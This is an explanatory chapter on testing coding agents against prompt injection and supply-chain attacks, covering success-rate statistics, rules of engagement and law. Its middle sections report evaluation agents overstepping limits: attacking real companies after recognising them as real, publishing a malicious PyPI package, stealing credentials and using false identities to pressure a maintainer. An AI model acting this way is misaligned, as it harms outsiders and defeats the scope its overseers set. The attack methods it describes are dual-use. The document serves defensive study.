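In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) sorted failures on a larger scale, using a test framework called AIShellJack. They planted 314 payloads, one at a time, in coding-rule files like those developers copy from public collections, then asked Cursor or GitHub Copilot, two popular coding tools, to tidy up a project according to those rules. Both tools had permission to run any command without asking, so the study left out the approval prompt that might have stopped some of the attacks.

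The team tested Cursor's automatic mode on five projects. On one of these, it also tested both Cursor and Copilot with Claude 4 Sonnet and with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were leading models in mid-2025. The team ran 314 payloads once in each of these nine setups, for a total of 2,826 results. The success rate ranged from 41.1% for Copilot with Gemini to 84.1% for Cursor's automatic mode on the most vulnerable of the five projects.

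The failures fell into three groups: the agent ran no commands, ran only harmless ones, or began the harmful action without finishing it. The mix varied a good deal. In Copilot, Gemini ran only harmless commands in 44.9% of tests and no commands in 11.5%, while the figures for Claude were 21.3% and 26.8%. Unfinished actions never exceeded 2.5%. It would be tempting to call everything else a refusal, but Liu and colleagues had no access to the conversations. They couldn't tell whether a model had refused the payload or overlooked it, and some agents may simply have run out of time, since each had only three minutes. (The breakdown also contains an error somewhere, because the shares for Cursor with Claude add up to nearly 104%.)

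The study's successes need similar care, because Liu and colleagues counted an attack as successful once the agent ran the harmful command, whether or not the command achieved its purpose. Two of them checked 339 results by hand and found that their program had identified successes with 99.1% accuracy, but that only 89.6% of the successful attacks had run to completion. A red team would list the rest as attempted but broken.

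*Cuckoo Attack*, by a different team (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), followed a payload through two stages in nine pairings of agent and editor. Six pairings ran Claude 4, and the others ran GPT-4.1, Qwen 3 and doubao-seed-1.6. In the first stage, an agent installing an MCP server read tampered instructions and wrote a planted command into its own configuration. In the second, the editor ran that command when it next started the server. The first stage worked in all nine pairings, and the second worked in eight, failing only in Cursor. Microsoft and ByteDance confirmed the flaw in their products.

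The team suspects, but didn't confirm, that Cursor rejects the particular way the payload combined two commands. A filter that narrow might stop few other payloads, so the failure is weak evidence about how Cursor would handle a different one. Liu and colleagues also noticed that agents often completed the requested edit but silently left out a planted command that looked out of place. A tester who searched only for refusal messages would miss this defence.

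Under some definitions, an attack that did harm can still count as a failure. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan AI. After removing duplicates, they had 271,588 attempts by 464 participants against 13 models, all released in 2025 or earlier, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Several of the models' vendors helped design the scenarios, though participants saw the models under random names.

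In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and its reply to the user gave no hint of it. By this standard, 8,648 attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and even the most resistant models did so in 1% to 3%. When the reply hinted at the harmful action, the attempt counted as a failure. That rule is sensible for studying concealment, but an honest reply does little to help a user if the agent has already opened the garage door.

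### Why the same payload gives different results

Language models generate text partly at random, so an agent may follow a planted instruction on one run and ignore it on the next, even if nothing else changes. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the competition's successful attacks, including on the models they had originally beaten, and many failed the second time. For the Claude and GPT models, which were among the most resistant, at least half worked again. A single success therefore proves that an attack is possible, but doesn't show how reliably it works.

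The choice of model matters even more. The 44 attacks in the rerun that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. A company whose employees use several models can't infer much about the others from a refusal by the strongest one. It also can't judge their resistance by their general ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) contributed to the analysis, and its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that more capable models weren't consistently more resistant.

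The harness also changes the results. In the AIShellJack study, Claude 4 Sonnet carried out 69.1% of the attacks in Cursor but 52.2% in Copilot, with the same payloads and project. In LivePI, all 15 attacks through group chats succeeded with all five models. Zhao and colleagues traced at least part of this to OpenClaw, which passed messages from anyone in the group to the model under the same label as the user's requests. Testers who saw a payload fail in an email and succeed in a chat might easily credit their wording for a difference caused by the harness.

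But wording can matter a lot. In a smaller test with 20 of their payloads, Liu and colleagues kept the requested action the same and changed only the text around it. Successes ranged from 0 to 19 out of 20. When they instead changed the developer's request to the agent, successes ranged from 15 to 19. So a note that "the team planted an instruction in a rules file" is too vague for anyone to repeat the test.

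Context and updates are harder to control because they can change without any action by the testers. Operation Pale Fire encountered both kinds of change, and Block adds that the tools each employee had enabled also affected what else was in the model's context.

To allow a retest, after a patch or just on another day, the record has to include the exact payload, the user's request, the permission settings, and the versions of the model, harness and extensions. It should also include the rest of the context where privacy allows. Details that seem minor can matter. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the attacks on Kimi K2, 30% worked with its reasoning mode on and 35% with it off. The highest success rate in the AIShellJack study came from Cursor's automatic mode, which chooses a model by itself, so the result can't be tied to a specific model and nobody could now repeat the test exactly.

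### What a run of failures can establish

Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, regardless of how the others turn out. All k tries then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 5% and k = 50, that chance is 92%. A payload that nearly always fails is therefore still useful to an attacker who can easily repeat it.

Testers who have seen only failures can use the same formula to find how high p might still be. Setting the chance of n failures in a row to 5%, or (1 − p)^n = 0.05, gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). When n is large, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. The result is a 95% upper bound on p, meaning that if the true rate were any higher, n failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

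| Independent tries | Chance of at least one success if p = 5% | Upper bound on p if all fail | Approximation 3/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 26% | 30% |
| 25 | 72% | 11% | 12% |
| 50 | 92% | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 99% | 3.0% | 3% |
| 250 | over 99.9% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

Block's first campaign left about 250 invitations unanswered. If the attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate is 1.2% per invitation. At that rate, another 250 invitations would still have a 95% chance of producing at least one success.

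The bound of 1.2% also applies to the whole route, not to the payload alone. If employees' agents read only 25 of the invitations, the bound on the payload is about 12%. Nobody knows how many they read, and if they read none, the campaign didn't test the payload.

The tries were also not fully independent. Many employees probably shared a model, and the faulty calendar update could spoil the attack for everyone who had installed it. Suppose the 25 readings came from five groups of employees, and everyone in a group always got the same result. The team would then have only five independent tries, and the bound would rise to 45%. Real correlations are seldom this extreme, but any such correlation leaves a team with less evidence than the number of tries suggests.

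The same arithmetic applies to defences and benchmarks. The LivePI gate stopped all 169 attacks, which seems to put its failure rate below 1.8%. Counting only the 46 attacks that had succeeded without the gate raises that bound to about 6.5%, and even this treats 46 different attacks as repeats of one. LivePI included only four attacks through links to code repositories, the channel closest to a coding agent's supply chain. All four succeeded against four of the five models, and two succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6. Four successes in four tries are compatible with a true rate as low as 47%. Zhao and colleagues warn against reading these four cases as a precise estimate and acknowledge that their results lack repeated runs and confidence intervals.

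In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) measured how repeating an attack affects its success rate. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes the tests, which used the AgentDojo benchmark on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The planted text was meant to make the agent do one of five things, ranging from sending a harmless email to running a malicious script. The average success rate was 57% on a single attempt and 80% after 25 attempts at each attack.

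The 80% success rate over 25 tries is lower than the simple formula predicts. If every attack had a 57% chance of success on each independent try, 25 tries would almost always produce at least one success, so the chances must have differed from case to case. For instance, if a fifth of the cases never worked and the rest worked 71% of the time, the averages would be 57% for one try and 80% for 25. Repeated tries will eventually succeed against a model that usually refuses but not against one that always does, and a tester can't tell from an average which kind they are facing.

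*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives each harmful query its own chance of success. It assumes these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Researchers fit the curve to the results of a few tries per query, then use it to predict the results of many. The expected share of queries that succeed at least once in N tries is 1 − B(α, β + N)/B(α, β), where B is the beta function. The method saves a lot of testing, but the prediction depends on the curve having roughly the right shape, because a few tries can't distinguish a query that never works from one that works once in a thousand.

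The rule of three also helps a team decide beforehand how many attempts it needs. To support a claim that a payload works less than 5% of the time, the team needs about 60 independent failures in which the agent definitely read the text. Sixty attempts on colleagues would annoy them and expose the campaign, so it makes more sense to measure the success rate on test machines with the same configuration and keep the live campaign for questions about people and procedures.

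### Stopping at the first success, and choosing the winner

A red team normally stops once it has reached its objective, which is reasonable but distorts any success rate it calculates afterwards. If the first success comes on try K, the obvious estimate is 1/K, which is too high on average because lucky early successes raise the average so much. For a payload with a true success rate of p, the estimate averages p × ln(1/p)/(1 − p). If p is 5%, that comes to 15.8%, roughly three times the true rate. The team can avoid this problem by fixing the number of tries in advance, or by running a fresh set of trials after the first success and counting only those.

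Reporting only the payload that worked causes a similar error. If a team tries 20 wordings ten times each, and every wording has a true success rate of 5%, there is an 83% chance that at least one will succeed twice or more. The team would then report a success rate of at least 20% for a payload that is no better than the other 19. This is one reason so many winning attacks from the competition failed when Dziemian and colleagues ran them again.

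To guard against this, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on a random subset of tasks in a simulated workplace and measured them on held-out tasks, so they couldn't have tuned the attacks to the tasks used for measurement. The strongest existing attack had succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other environments.

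The old figure of 11%, by contrast, understated the risk. It came from attacks devised before this version of Claude existed, which the model resisted much better than its predecessor had. A client who saw only that figure would have thought the model far safer than it was against attackers willing to study it. The age of the payloads therefore belongs in a report too, especially if they all failed.

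Rates from the public competition have a different problem, because participants chose which models and scenarios to attack and how often. A few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results, so the 0.5% rate for Claude Opus 4.5 doesn't describe either an expert's or a beginner's chance of success. Unlike most real attackers, participants also saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks and warn against using them to measure security in real deployments.

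The success rate also depends on which attempts are counted. Participants could watch how an agent responded before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted only 67,634 of their 271,588 attempts. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Most red teams make a similar selection when they rehearse privately and record only the attempts they consider serious, so a client can't interpret their success rate without knowing how many rehearsals they ran.

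## Who can authorise a test, and what the rules of engagement settle

A live campaign affects a company's staff and suppliers, and sometimes strangers, so testers need permission before they start. Authorisation is permission to do a particular thing to a system, given by someone entitled to control access to it. A client can authorise only what it controls, and a coding agent's supply chain rarely has a single owner. A developer's laptop may run one company's harness, send text to another company's model, fetch packages from a public registry and open a repository on a code host.

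Testers and clients record permission for the test in the rules of engagement, a written agreement on what the testers may touch, what methods they may use, when the test stops and whom the testers tell.

### Whose permission covers what

| Who | What they can permit | What they can't permit |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Attacks on its own laptops, build servers, private registry and settings, and within employment law some deception of its staff | Attacks on a supplier's servers or an outsider's machine |
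| Agent's vendor | Attacks on its own servers, often through a bug bounty | Attacks on its customers' machines |
| Model provider | Use of its model for attacks that its normal terms forbid | Whatever the model then does to other people's systems |
| Package registry | Publication of a test package | Running that package on the machines of people who install it |
| Code host | Test accounts and test repositories | Changes to other people's projects, or deception of their maintainers |
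| Owner of the data | Reading or copying the data | Access to the system that holds it |

Testers can easily stretch an employer's permission too far. Suppose an insurance company wants to know whether a stranger could get its coding agent to run a program. The head of security signs a letter that lets testers attack "the agent and everything it loads". The testers plan to attack first through a calendar event the agent will read, and then through an unpinned package in its MCP configuration.

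The insurer's testers create the calendar event from an outside account, and the calendar provider delivers it to an employee. The insurer can allow hostile text into its employees' calendars and its own agent's context, but it can't give the testers permission to use the provider's service for an attack. That permission depends on the terms the testers accepted when they opened the account, and the provider can slow them down or close the account even if the insurer has authorised the test. Block had a mild version of this problem in Operation Pale Fire, when Google limited its invitations. The insurer's testers could ask the provider for permission. They could also create the event from an account inside the company, which would still test how the agent handles the text but not whether an outsider could deliver it.

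The test package raises a more serious problem because anybody can install it from a public registry, including security firms that automatically download new packages to scan them for malware. The insurer can authorise installation on its own build server, but neither it nor the registry can consent for the owners of other machines. The testers can avoid this by using the insurer's private registry, though they then learn nothing about the public registry's checks.

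So the head of security promised more than the insurer could give. A better letter would name the systems and attach the consent of any outside company whose service the test will use. It would also deal with data separately, because an employer can let testers into a database while its contracts or data-protection law may forbid showing them the customer records inside.

### Internal teams, contractors, bounties and private research

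An internal red team can often get its employer's permission in a day, and it knows which systems matter. But informal permission is risky. A manager who approves a test over lunch may not control the build server the team wants to test, and nobody will have written down what the team may do there. Testers also have no special rights over outside services just because they are employees.

A contractor starts with no access and no authority, so it has more reason to insist on a written agreement. But each extra company adds a chance for misunderstanding. The client may hire a testing firm that rents an environment from someone else, and each may assume another has checked the network. A misunderstanding of this kind between Anthropic and a partner led to four break-ins in 2026.

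A bug bounty is a company's standing offer to let anyone test the products it lists, using the kinds of attack it allows, as long as they keep to its terms. Researchers don't have to negotiate, but they usually can't ask for an exception, and the offer covers only what the company controls. Bounties therefore suit a flaw in a harness much better than a campaign against a company's staff. Because terms change, a careful researcher keeps a dated copy of the version she relied on.

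Research on one's own machine needs the fewest permissions. A researcher who wants to see whether a harness starts a server too early can create a hostile repository, open it on a spare computer and watch. In LivePI, Zhao and colleagues extended this approach to live services. They gave their agent test accounts on WhatsApp, Slack, Telegram and Gmail, a folder of simulated private data, and a real cryptocurrency wallet with a limited balance. The agent could send real messages and lose real money, but the accounts and the money were the researchers' own. The services belonged to other companies, so the team was still bound by those companies' terms.

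### What the law protects

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. The Department of Justice's *9-48.000*, the part of its manual for prosecutors that covers the Act (last updated in May 2022), tells them to decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant carried out, and intended, good-faith security research. Research qualifies if the person accessed the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, planned the work to avoid harm to individuals or the public, and used the findings mainly to make that class of product or its users safer. When it announced the policy, the Department warned that calling something research is no "free pass", and gave the example of someone who finds flaws in order to extort the owners.

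Under the policy, prosecutors also won't charge someone with access "without authorization" if anybody entitled to permit the access had done so, or if the defendant didn't know the facts that made it unauthorised. They won't treat a breach of a public web service's terms as a crime in itself. A researcher who breaks a model provider's rules might lose her account, but under this policy she shouldn't face a federal charge for that alone. But if the provider expressly withdraws its permission, for instance in a clear letter that she receives and understands, the Department of Justice will consider any further access unauthorised.

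This policy is useful protection, but it only instructs federal prosecutors, and the Department states that nobody can enforce it against the Department in court. Krebs on Security's *What Counts as “Good Faith Security Research?”* (2022) reports that legal experts still advised researchers to be careful, because the policy provides no defence at trial and doesn't prevent civil suits. *Department of Justice Updates Criminal Enforcement Policy for CFAA Violations*, from the law firm Kaufman & Canoles, explains that the Act provides for civil as well as criminal penalties. A company damaged by a test could therefore sue even if prosecutors don't charge the tester. The requirement to avoid harm is also hard to meet with a package on a public registry, because its author can't know who will install it.

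Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, access is unauthorised unless the person has the right to control it or has permission from someone who does. As originally passed, the Act has no defence for good-faith research, so a researcher in Britain depends more on getting consent from the right person. Parliament may have added a defence since, so the current law is worth checking before a test.

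Companies can fill part of the gap with a safe harbour, a promise not to act against researchers who follow certain conditions. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI developers promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. The second promise matters because a suspension can end a project even when nobody goes to court. But a safe harbour binds only the company that offers it, so a model provider's promise does not protect researchers from a complaint by a package registry or by a developer whose laptop ran the payload.

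### The clauses of a rules-of-engagement document

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a template for rules of engagement in its 2008 testing guide, SP 800-115. Under the guide, the rules authorise testers to carry out the agreed activities without asking permission each time. Vague wording is therefore risky, because testers will settle any doubt themselves, perhaps when they are close to their objective. The guide long predates coding agents, so testers have to add terms covering models and harnesses.

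The scope clause should list what the testers may touch and exclude everything else, since nobody can list in advance everything an agent might reach. For a coding agent, the list includes repositories, accounts, MCP servers and outgoing connections as well as machines. The clause should also state that a system isn't in scope merely because a permitted machine can connect to it.

If the test involves deception, the client has to decide whom the testers may deceive and what story they may use. A false meeting invitation is fairly mild, while a false warning about someone's job could cause real distress, and the company would learn little more from it. The client's permission covers its own staff at most, but Pale Fire's false bug report went through public channels, so an outside contributor could conceivably have picked it up.

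A harmless payload proves that it ran and does nothing else. Developers copy repositories and packages, so the testers should assume the payload will end up somewhere unexpected. They can make it exit immediately on any machine that isn't on an agreed list, and stop working after the test ends.

Planted credentials let a team demonstrate a theft without touching a real secret. The client creates a key that looks genuine, opens nothing of value and raises an alert when someone uses it. If the testers find a real key, the rules should require them to report it and not use it, even if using it would make the demonstration more convincing.

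Records need protection too, because the log of a coding agent's session can contain source code, passwords and private messages. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, grades its data and credentials on one scale of sensitivity, from published material up to highly sensitive information such as details of a model's training. Results from public models rank near the bottom, while unpublished results from private models, and the keys to those models, rank higher. A red team could also grade keys alongside logs, because encrypting a log offers little protection if the key to the client's repositories is in a shared folder.

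Each side also needs a contact who can answer at any hour and has the power to stop the test. At least one defender should know how to check whether an alert comes from the testers. Otherwise the defenders may spend a night on a false emergency or dismiss a real attack as part of the exercise. Testers should stop if they cause damage, and should stop and ask if they can't tell who owns a system. They need a list of everything they created so that it can be cleaned up, including accounts on outside services, which are easy to forget because deleting the test machine doesn't remove them.

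For the insurer, a short version might read as follows.

1. Authority: The head of infrastructure, who controls the systems in clause 2, permits this test from 2 to 13 November 2026. No supplier has given permission for attacks on its services, and the testers will not attack them.
2. Scope: The testers may use laptops L1 to L4, build server B1, the private package registry and the repository made for this test. Everything else is out of scope, including any system that these can reach.
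3. Network: The client will block all outgoing connections from these machines except those to the private registry, the test repository, the model provider and the testers' server. Both sides will check the block before the test starts.
4. Deception: The testers may pose as an invented colleague to the four developers who have agreed to take part. They will not contact anyone else, imitate a real person or mention pay, health or discipline.
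5. Payload: The test package will send the machine's name to the testers' server and exit. It will do nothing on other machines, or after 13 November.
6. Credentials: The client will plant one dummy key, which raises an alert when anyone uses it. The testers will report any other key they find within an hour and will not use it.
7. Data: The testers will encrypt session logs, leave personal details out of the report and delete the logs after 90 days.
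8. Contacts: One named person on each side will answer the telephone at any hour. The manager on duty in the client's security team will know about the test, but the analysts will not.
9. Stopping: Either side may stop the test at any time. The testers will stop at once if they reach customer data, a system outside clause 2 or a system whose owner they cannot identify.
10. Clean-up: The testers will log everything they create or install and remove it by 16 November. The client will check the log and cancel the dummy key.

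These rules make the test less realistic. The four developers know that a test is coming, so they may be more suspicious than usual of a strange message, and their behaviour is weaker evidence of how the rest of the staff would react. The network block also removes one route by which a real thief could send data out. Both limitations are acceptable in a first test, provided that the report mentions them.

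### Anthropic's four break-ins

A human tester who can't identify a system's owner can call someone to ask, but an AI agent may guess. In 2026, several agents guessed wrong during evaluations of how well AI models can hack. These evaluations didn't test a coding agent's supply chain, but the agents were attackers working within limits that people had set, and in two cases they attacked outsiders through the software supply chain.

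Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a model has to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve hidden information. According to the prompts, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but it could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment.

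In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching a fictional company whose name matched a real website's domain. It attacked the real company instead, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. The model identified the system as real in all four runs but carried on. In a different exercise, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after identifying the machine as unrelated to the exercise.

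The package that ran on 15 systems came from Claude Mythos 5. The model found a fictional company's setup instructions, which named a package missing from the public registry PyPI, and published a malicious package under that name for the company to install. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour. By then it had run on a scanner at a real security company, and the model used stolen credentials to get further into that company's systems. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, but it then persuaded itself that its environment was simulated.

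Anthropic found these cases by searching 141,006 evaluation runs. The search missed some transcripts, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. According to CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says*, the model tried eight times to quit, but a configuration error prevented it. It then broke into an outsider's machine and read someone's personal information. The session ended only when the model reached its usage limit.

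The most obvious omission was a scope clause. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that none of the four prompts specified which systems the model could attack. Anthropic thinks a clear list of permitted targets would probably have kept Claude off the internet. That is plausible, but Opus 4.7 continued after it knew its target was real, and Anthropic hasn't reported testing the same exercise with better instructions. Checking the network before each exercise would have been more dependable, because it would have worked whatever the model believed.

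The fourth incident also shows that an agent given a stop condition needs a way to stop. Opus 4.6 had correctly concluded that it couldn't finish the task, and a working exit might well have prevented the break-in. Live monitoring could have helped in every case, since the sessions involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, according to noze. Anthropic couldn't rely on the victims to raise the alarm. When it tried to contact the first three organisations in July, it reached two, and neither had noticed anything.

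Anthropic's explanation changed between the two reports. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. By September, CBS News reports, it attributed the models' behaviour to two forms of misalignment: they interpreted evidence in ways that justified their actions, and they kept pursuing the task even when this could do harm. An evaluator might respond to the first explanation by fixing the network and to the second by retraining the model. The network still comes first in rules of engagement, because Anthropic believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

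### AISI's 19 unsanctioned actions

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately gave its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks in July 2026. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that AISI had not sanctioned. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, took the other two in a single run. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used, so the nine runs were not independent.

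In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created false identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the change. It also planned to plant instructions for other people's coding agents. The maintainer refused the code. According to an extract from AISI's technical paper in a post by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), a suspicious member of the public ran the code in an isolated environment, and the agent then briefly had access to that environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

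Unlike Anthropic's prompts, AISI's contained a scope clause. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* reports that the prompt listed the networks in and out of scope, but didn't say how the agents could use the public internet and didn't forbid social engineering (deceiving people to get access). This is some evidence that a list of systems isn't enough. The comparison is imperfect because in some runs a configuration error had put the intended entry route out of scope, so the agent believed it couldn't succeed within the rules. But AISI notes that some agents behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

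AISI says it hadn't been clear before that models with alignment training needed such instructions. In other words, it relied on that training instead of a deception clause. Willison was not at all surprised that agents with open internet access and no safety filters attacked real targets. He is probably right about the attacks in general, but the false identities were harder to foresee. AISI had never before seen a model target real people with social engineering.

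A ban on deception would have been easy to add, but a limit on network access would have been stronger. The agents needed the internet to download tools, but AISI could have restricted them to a few approved sites or supplied local copies. It already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations and is now building them into its simulated networks. An approved site is still a risk if an agent can publish there. For example, GitHub is an obvious source of tools, but the agent also used it to approach the maintainer.

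The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, but AISI discovered it only on the 28th, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI contained the incident within about an hour, and Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that AISI briefed the authorities the same day. The emergency procedure worked well, but nobody had been watching the runs closely enough to use it earlier. Deleting the accounts between runs would have stopped later agents from using them. AISI later worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the users they had contacted.

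Live monitoring is worth having even when the network check passes, because network limits can fail. According to Anthropic, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated environment earlier in July through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

It is less clear who is responsible for a break-in that no person chose. Federal prosecutors in the United States have discretion, so Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer who founded the security company ImmuniWeb, overstates their duty when he argues in SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* that prosecutors must investigate if a victim complains and must indict if an offence is plausible. The Department of Justice also expects them to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and Anthropic and Irregular both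 thought that the environment was sealed. The Department's policy doesn't address whose knowledge counts when a program has picked the target. The victims could still bring a civil claim.

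## Tests that reach people and public registries without their consent

Rules of engagement bind a client and its testers, but a package on a public registry can end up on the machines of people who have no connection to either. Some researchers accept this as a side effect, while others intend it, because they want to learn how ordinary reviewers and users behave without warning.

1. Laboratory tests can't show whether reviewers and users would catch a bad component.
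2. A harmless payload does little damage.
3. What the researchers learn protects many more people than the test affects.
4. A live test is therefore justified, even without the consent of the people it reaches.

### Two planted skills

In January 2026 Jamieson O'Reilly, the founder of the security firm Dvuln, published a skill on ClawHub (then called ClawdHub), a public catalogue for the agent OpenClaw. He faked its download count, pushing it past 4,000 and to the top of the catalogue. By his own account, 16 developers in seven countries ran the skill within eight hours. It contacted his server to prove that it had run, but he deliberately left out anything that would collect files, credentials or machine names. Cisco later examined a skill of the same name and classed it as malware. This is understandable, because an outsider can't tell whether a program that quietly contacts a stranger's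 server was written with good intentions.

AIR, a security firm, ran a much larger experiment with a skill presented as a way to build landing pages using Stitch, Google's design tool. According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR submitted the skill to a marketplace repository on GitHub with about 36,000 stars, and the maintainers accepted it after a few days. AIR then advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers. The skill directed agents to setup instructions on an outside website that AIR controlled. At first the link led to Google's genuine documentation. Once many people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script.

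The script sent each user's email address to AIR and did nothing else. AIR counted the addresses and says it reached roughly 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts. Nobody has confirmed this figure, and AIR has a reason to prefer a large one because it sells a vetted marketplace for agent add-ons.

Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026), an automated audit in the skills.sh registry, rated a skill of that name safe on 23 April and mistook AIR's website for the vendor's. AIR published its report, *The Story of Skills*, on 22 June. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* repeats AIR's statement that the plugin, in which the marketplace stored the skill, reached more than 26,000 agents before its removal. But Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, found the skill file still in the marketplace's repository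 on 23 September, three months after the report.

The Hacker News mentions no agreement with the marketplace's maintainers or with the users, and no message to the users afterwards. AIR could hardly have warned the reviewers who handled the submission without spoiling the test, but it had the users' email addresses and could easily have told them once the test was over.

### Hijacked skills that were already there

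AIR's other large figure comes from research it calls SkillJacking. Help Net Security reports that AIR found 925 skills in active use that had been hijacked from their original maintainers and that reached 134,000 agents. The article also says that AIR "demonstrated" this kind of takeover, but it is unclear whether AIR's researchers took over any skills themselves or only found skills that others had taken.

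Looking up who controls a public repository affects nobody, but taking one over would let the researchers send instructions to every agent that still fetches the skill, even if they only wanted to keep criminals out. They would also become responsible for guarding the repository for as long as anyone used the skill.

Researchers can measure how many skills are exposed to repository takeovers without taking over any repositories. In the attack CraftedSignal (2026) describes, a developer renames a GitHub account, and an attacker claims the old username and recreates the repository where agents still look for it. One study found 121 skills that relied on seven repositories vulnerable to this attack, and the most popular of those skills had over 2,000 downloads.

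Observation can also show what users install. Researchers at Zenity Labs found that criminals on skills.sh had copied existing skills, waited until the copies were popular and then added instructions to steal credentials. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, one family of these skills had over 1.7 million installs, though that isn't a count of separate users. After Zenity reported the skills, Microsoft and Vercel, which runs the registry, removed them, but people who had already installed them still had to delete them by hand. A researcher's skill can likewise keep running after it is withdrawn from a marketplace.

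The best reason for a researcher to plant a component is that they then know when it arrived, what was wrong with it and whether a reviewer rejected it. Someone who only observes attacks sees just those that got through and were later noticed.

### What only a live test can show

AIR could have established much of what it reported without involving any users. Scanners had missed the skill because they examined its files and not the page behind the link. Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026), published 19 days before AIR's report, describes how the firm got past the scanners used by ClawHub and skills.sh and one from Cisco, to which it submitted improvements. Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners built to stop* (2026) covers a larger laboratory study at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Researchers disguised 1,613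 malicious skills from an archive, and one of their two methods evaded every scanner more than 90% of the time. AIR's experiment was already under way by then, so it can't have relied on these results, but they show that laboratory tests could reveal whether scanners miss malicious skills.

Snyk notes that in early 2026 anyone with an instruction file and a week-old GitHub account could publish on ClawHub without a security review. O'Reilly's experiment therefore had no security review to test, but it could show that developers trusted a download count that one person had invented.

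Defenders of live tests have a point about human behaviour. A volunteer in a laboratory who knows that some skills are malicious will read them more suspiciously than a designer who has just seen an advertisement. But AIR's results are less informative than the large number of installs makes them appear. Its skill passed one marketplace's human review once, which would happen one time in 20 even if reviewers caught 95% of such submissions. The number of installs also depended on the advertising, and it can't be turned into a rate without knowing how many people saw the advertisement and decided against the skill.

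The scale of AIR's experiment is hard to defend on these grounds. O'Reilly needed only 16 developers to show that some people would run a popular skill from a stranger. The next 25,000 or so agents in AIR's experiment added almost nothing to that finding, and each ran an outsider's script on another machine. A limit of a few dozen runs would have preserved most of the evidence.

### Harmless payloads and open channels

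A payload that sends an email address does little harm compared with one that steals passwords. The larger risk came from the web page that delivered it, because AIR could change the page at any time and agents would follow the new version. As long as the skill remained in use, those 26,000 users depended on AIR to keep its website secure and its employees honest. An intruder who took over the site, or anyone who later acquired its address, could replace the harmless script with a real infostealer.

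Even if nothing goes wrong, a test can take up other people's time. If 1% of the 26,000 users had a security team that noticed the script, and each investigation took four hours, the investigations would take 1,040 hours in total. The 1% and the four hours are invented, but testers who call a payload harmless have usually considered damage to files and left out the time someone spends confirming that there was none.

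Researchers can reply that good design reduces these problems. They can give the payload an expiry date, make it reject later instructions, and stop it after a set number of runs. It can also show a notice on the user's screen that explains the test and how to remove the skill. With the notice, researchers don't have to choose between collecting no personal data, as O'Reilly did, and collecting enough to contact people afterwards. AIR needed a page that could change, since that was the weakness under test, but it could have shown the weakness by changing the page once, to a plain notice. This reply is convincing for a small, short test, but weaker for a skill that stays in a public repository after the test, because the researcher no longer controls where it goes.

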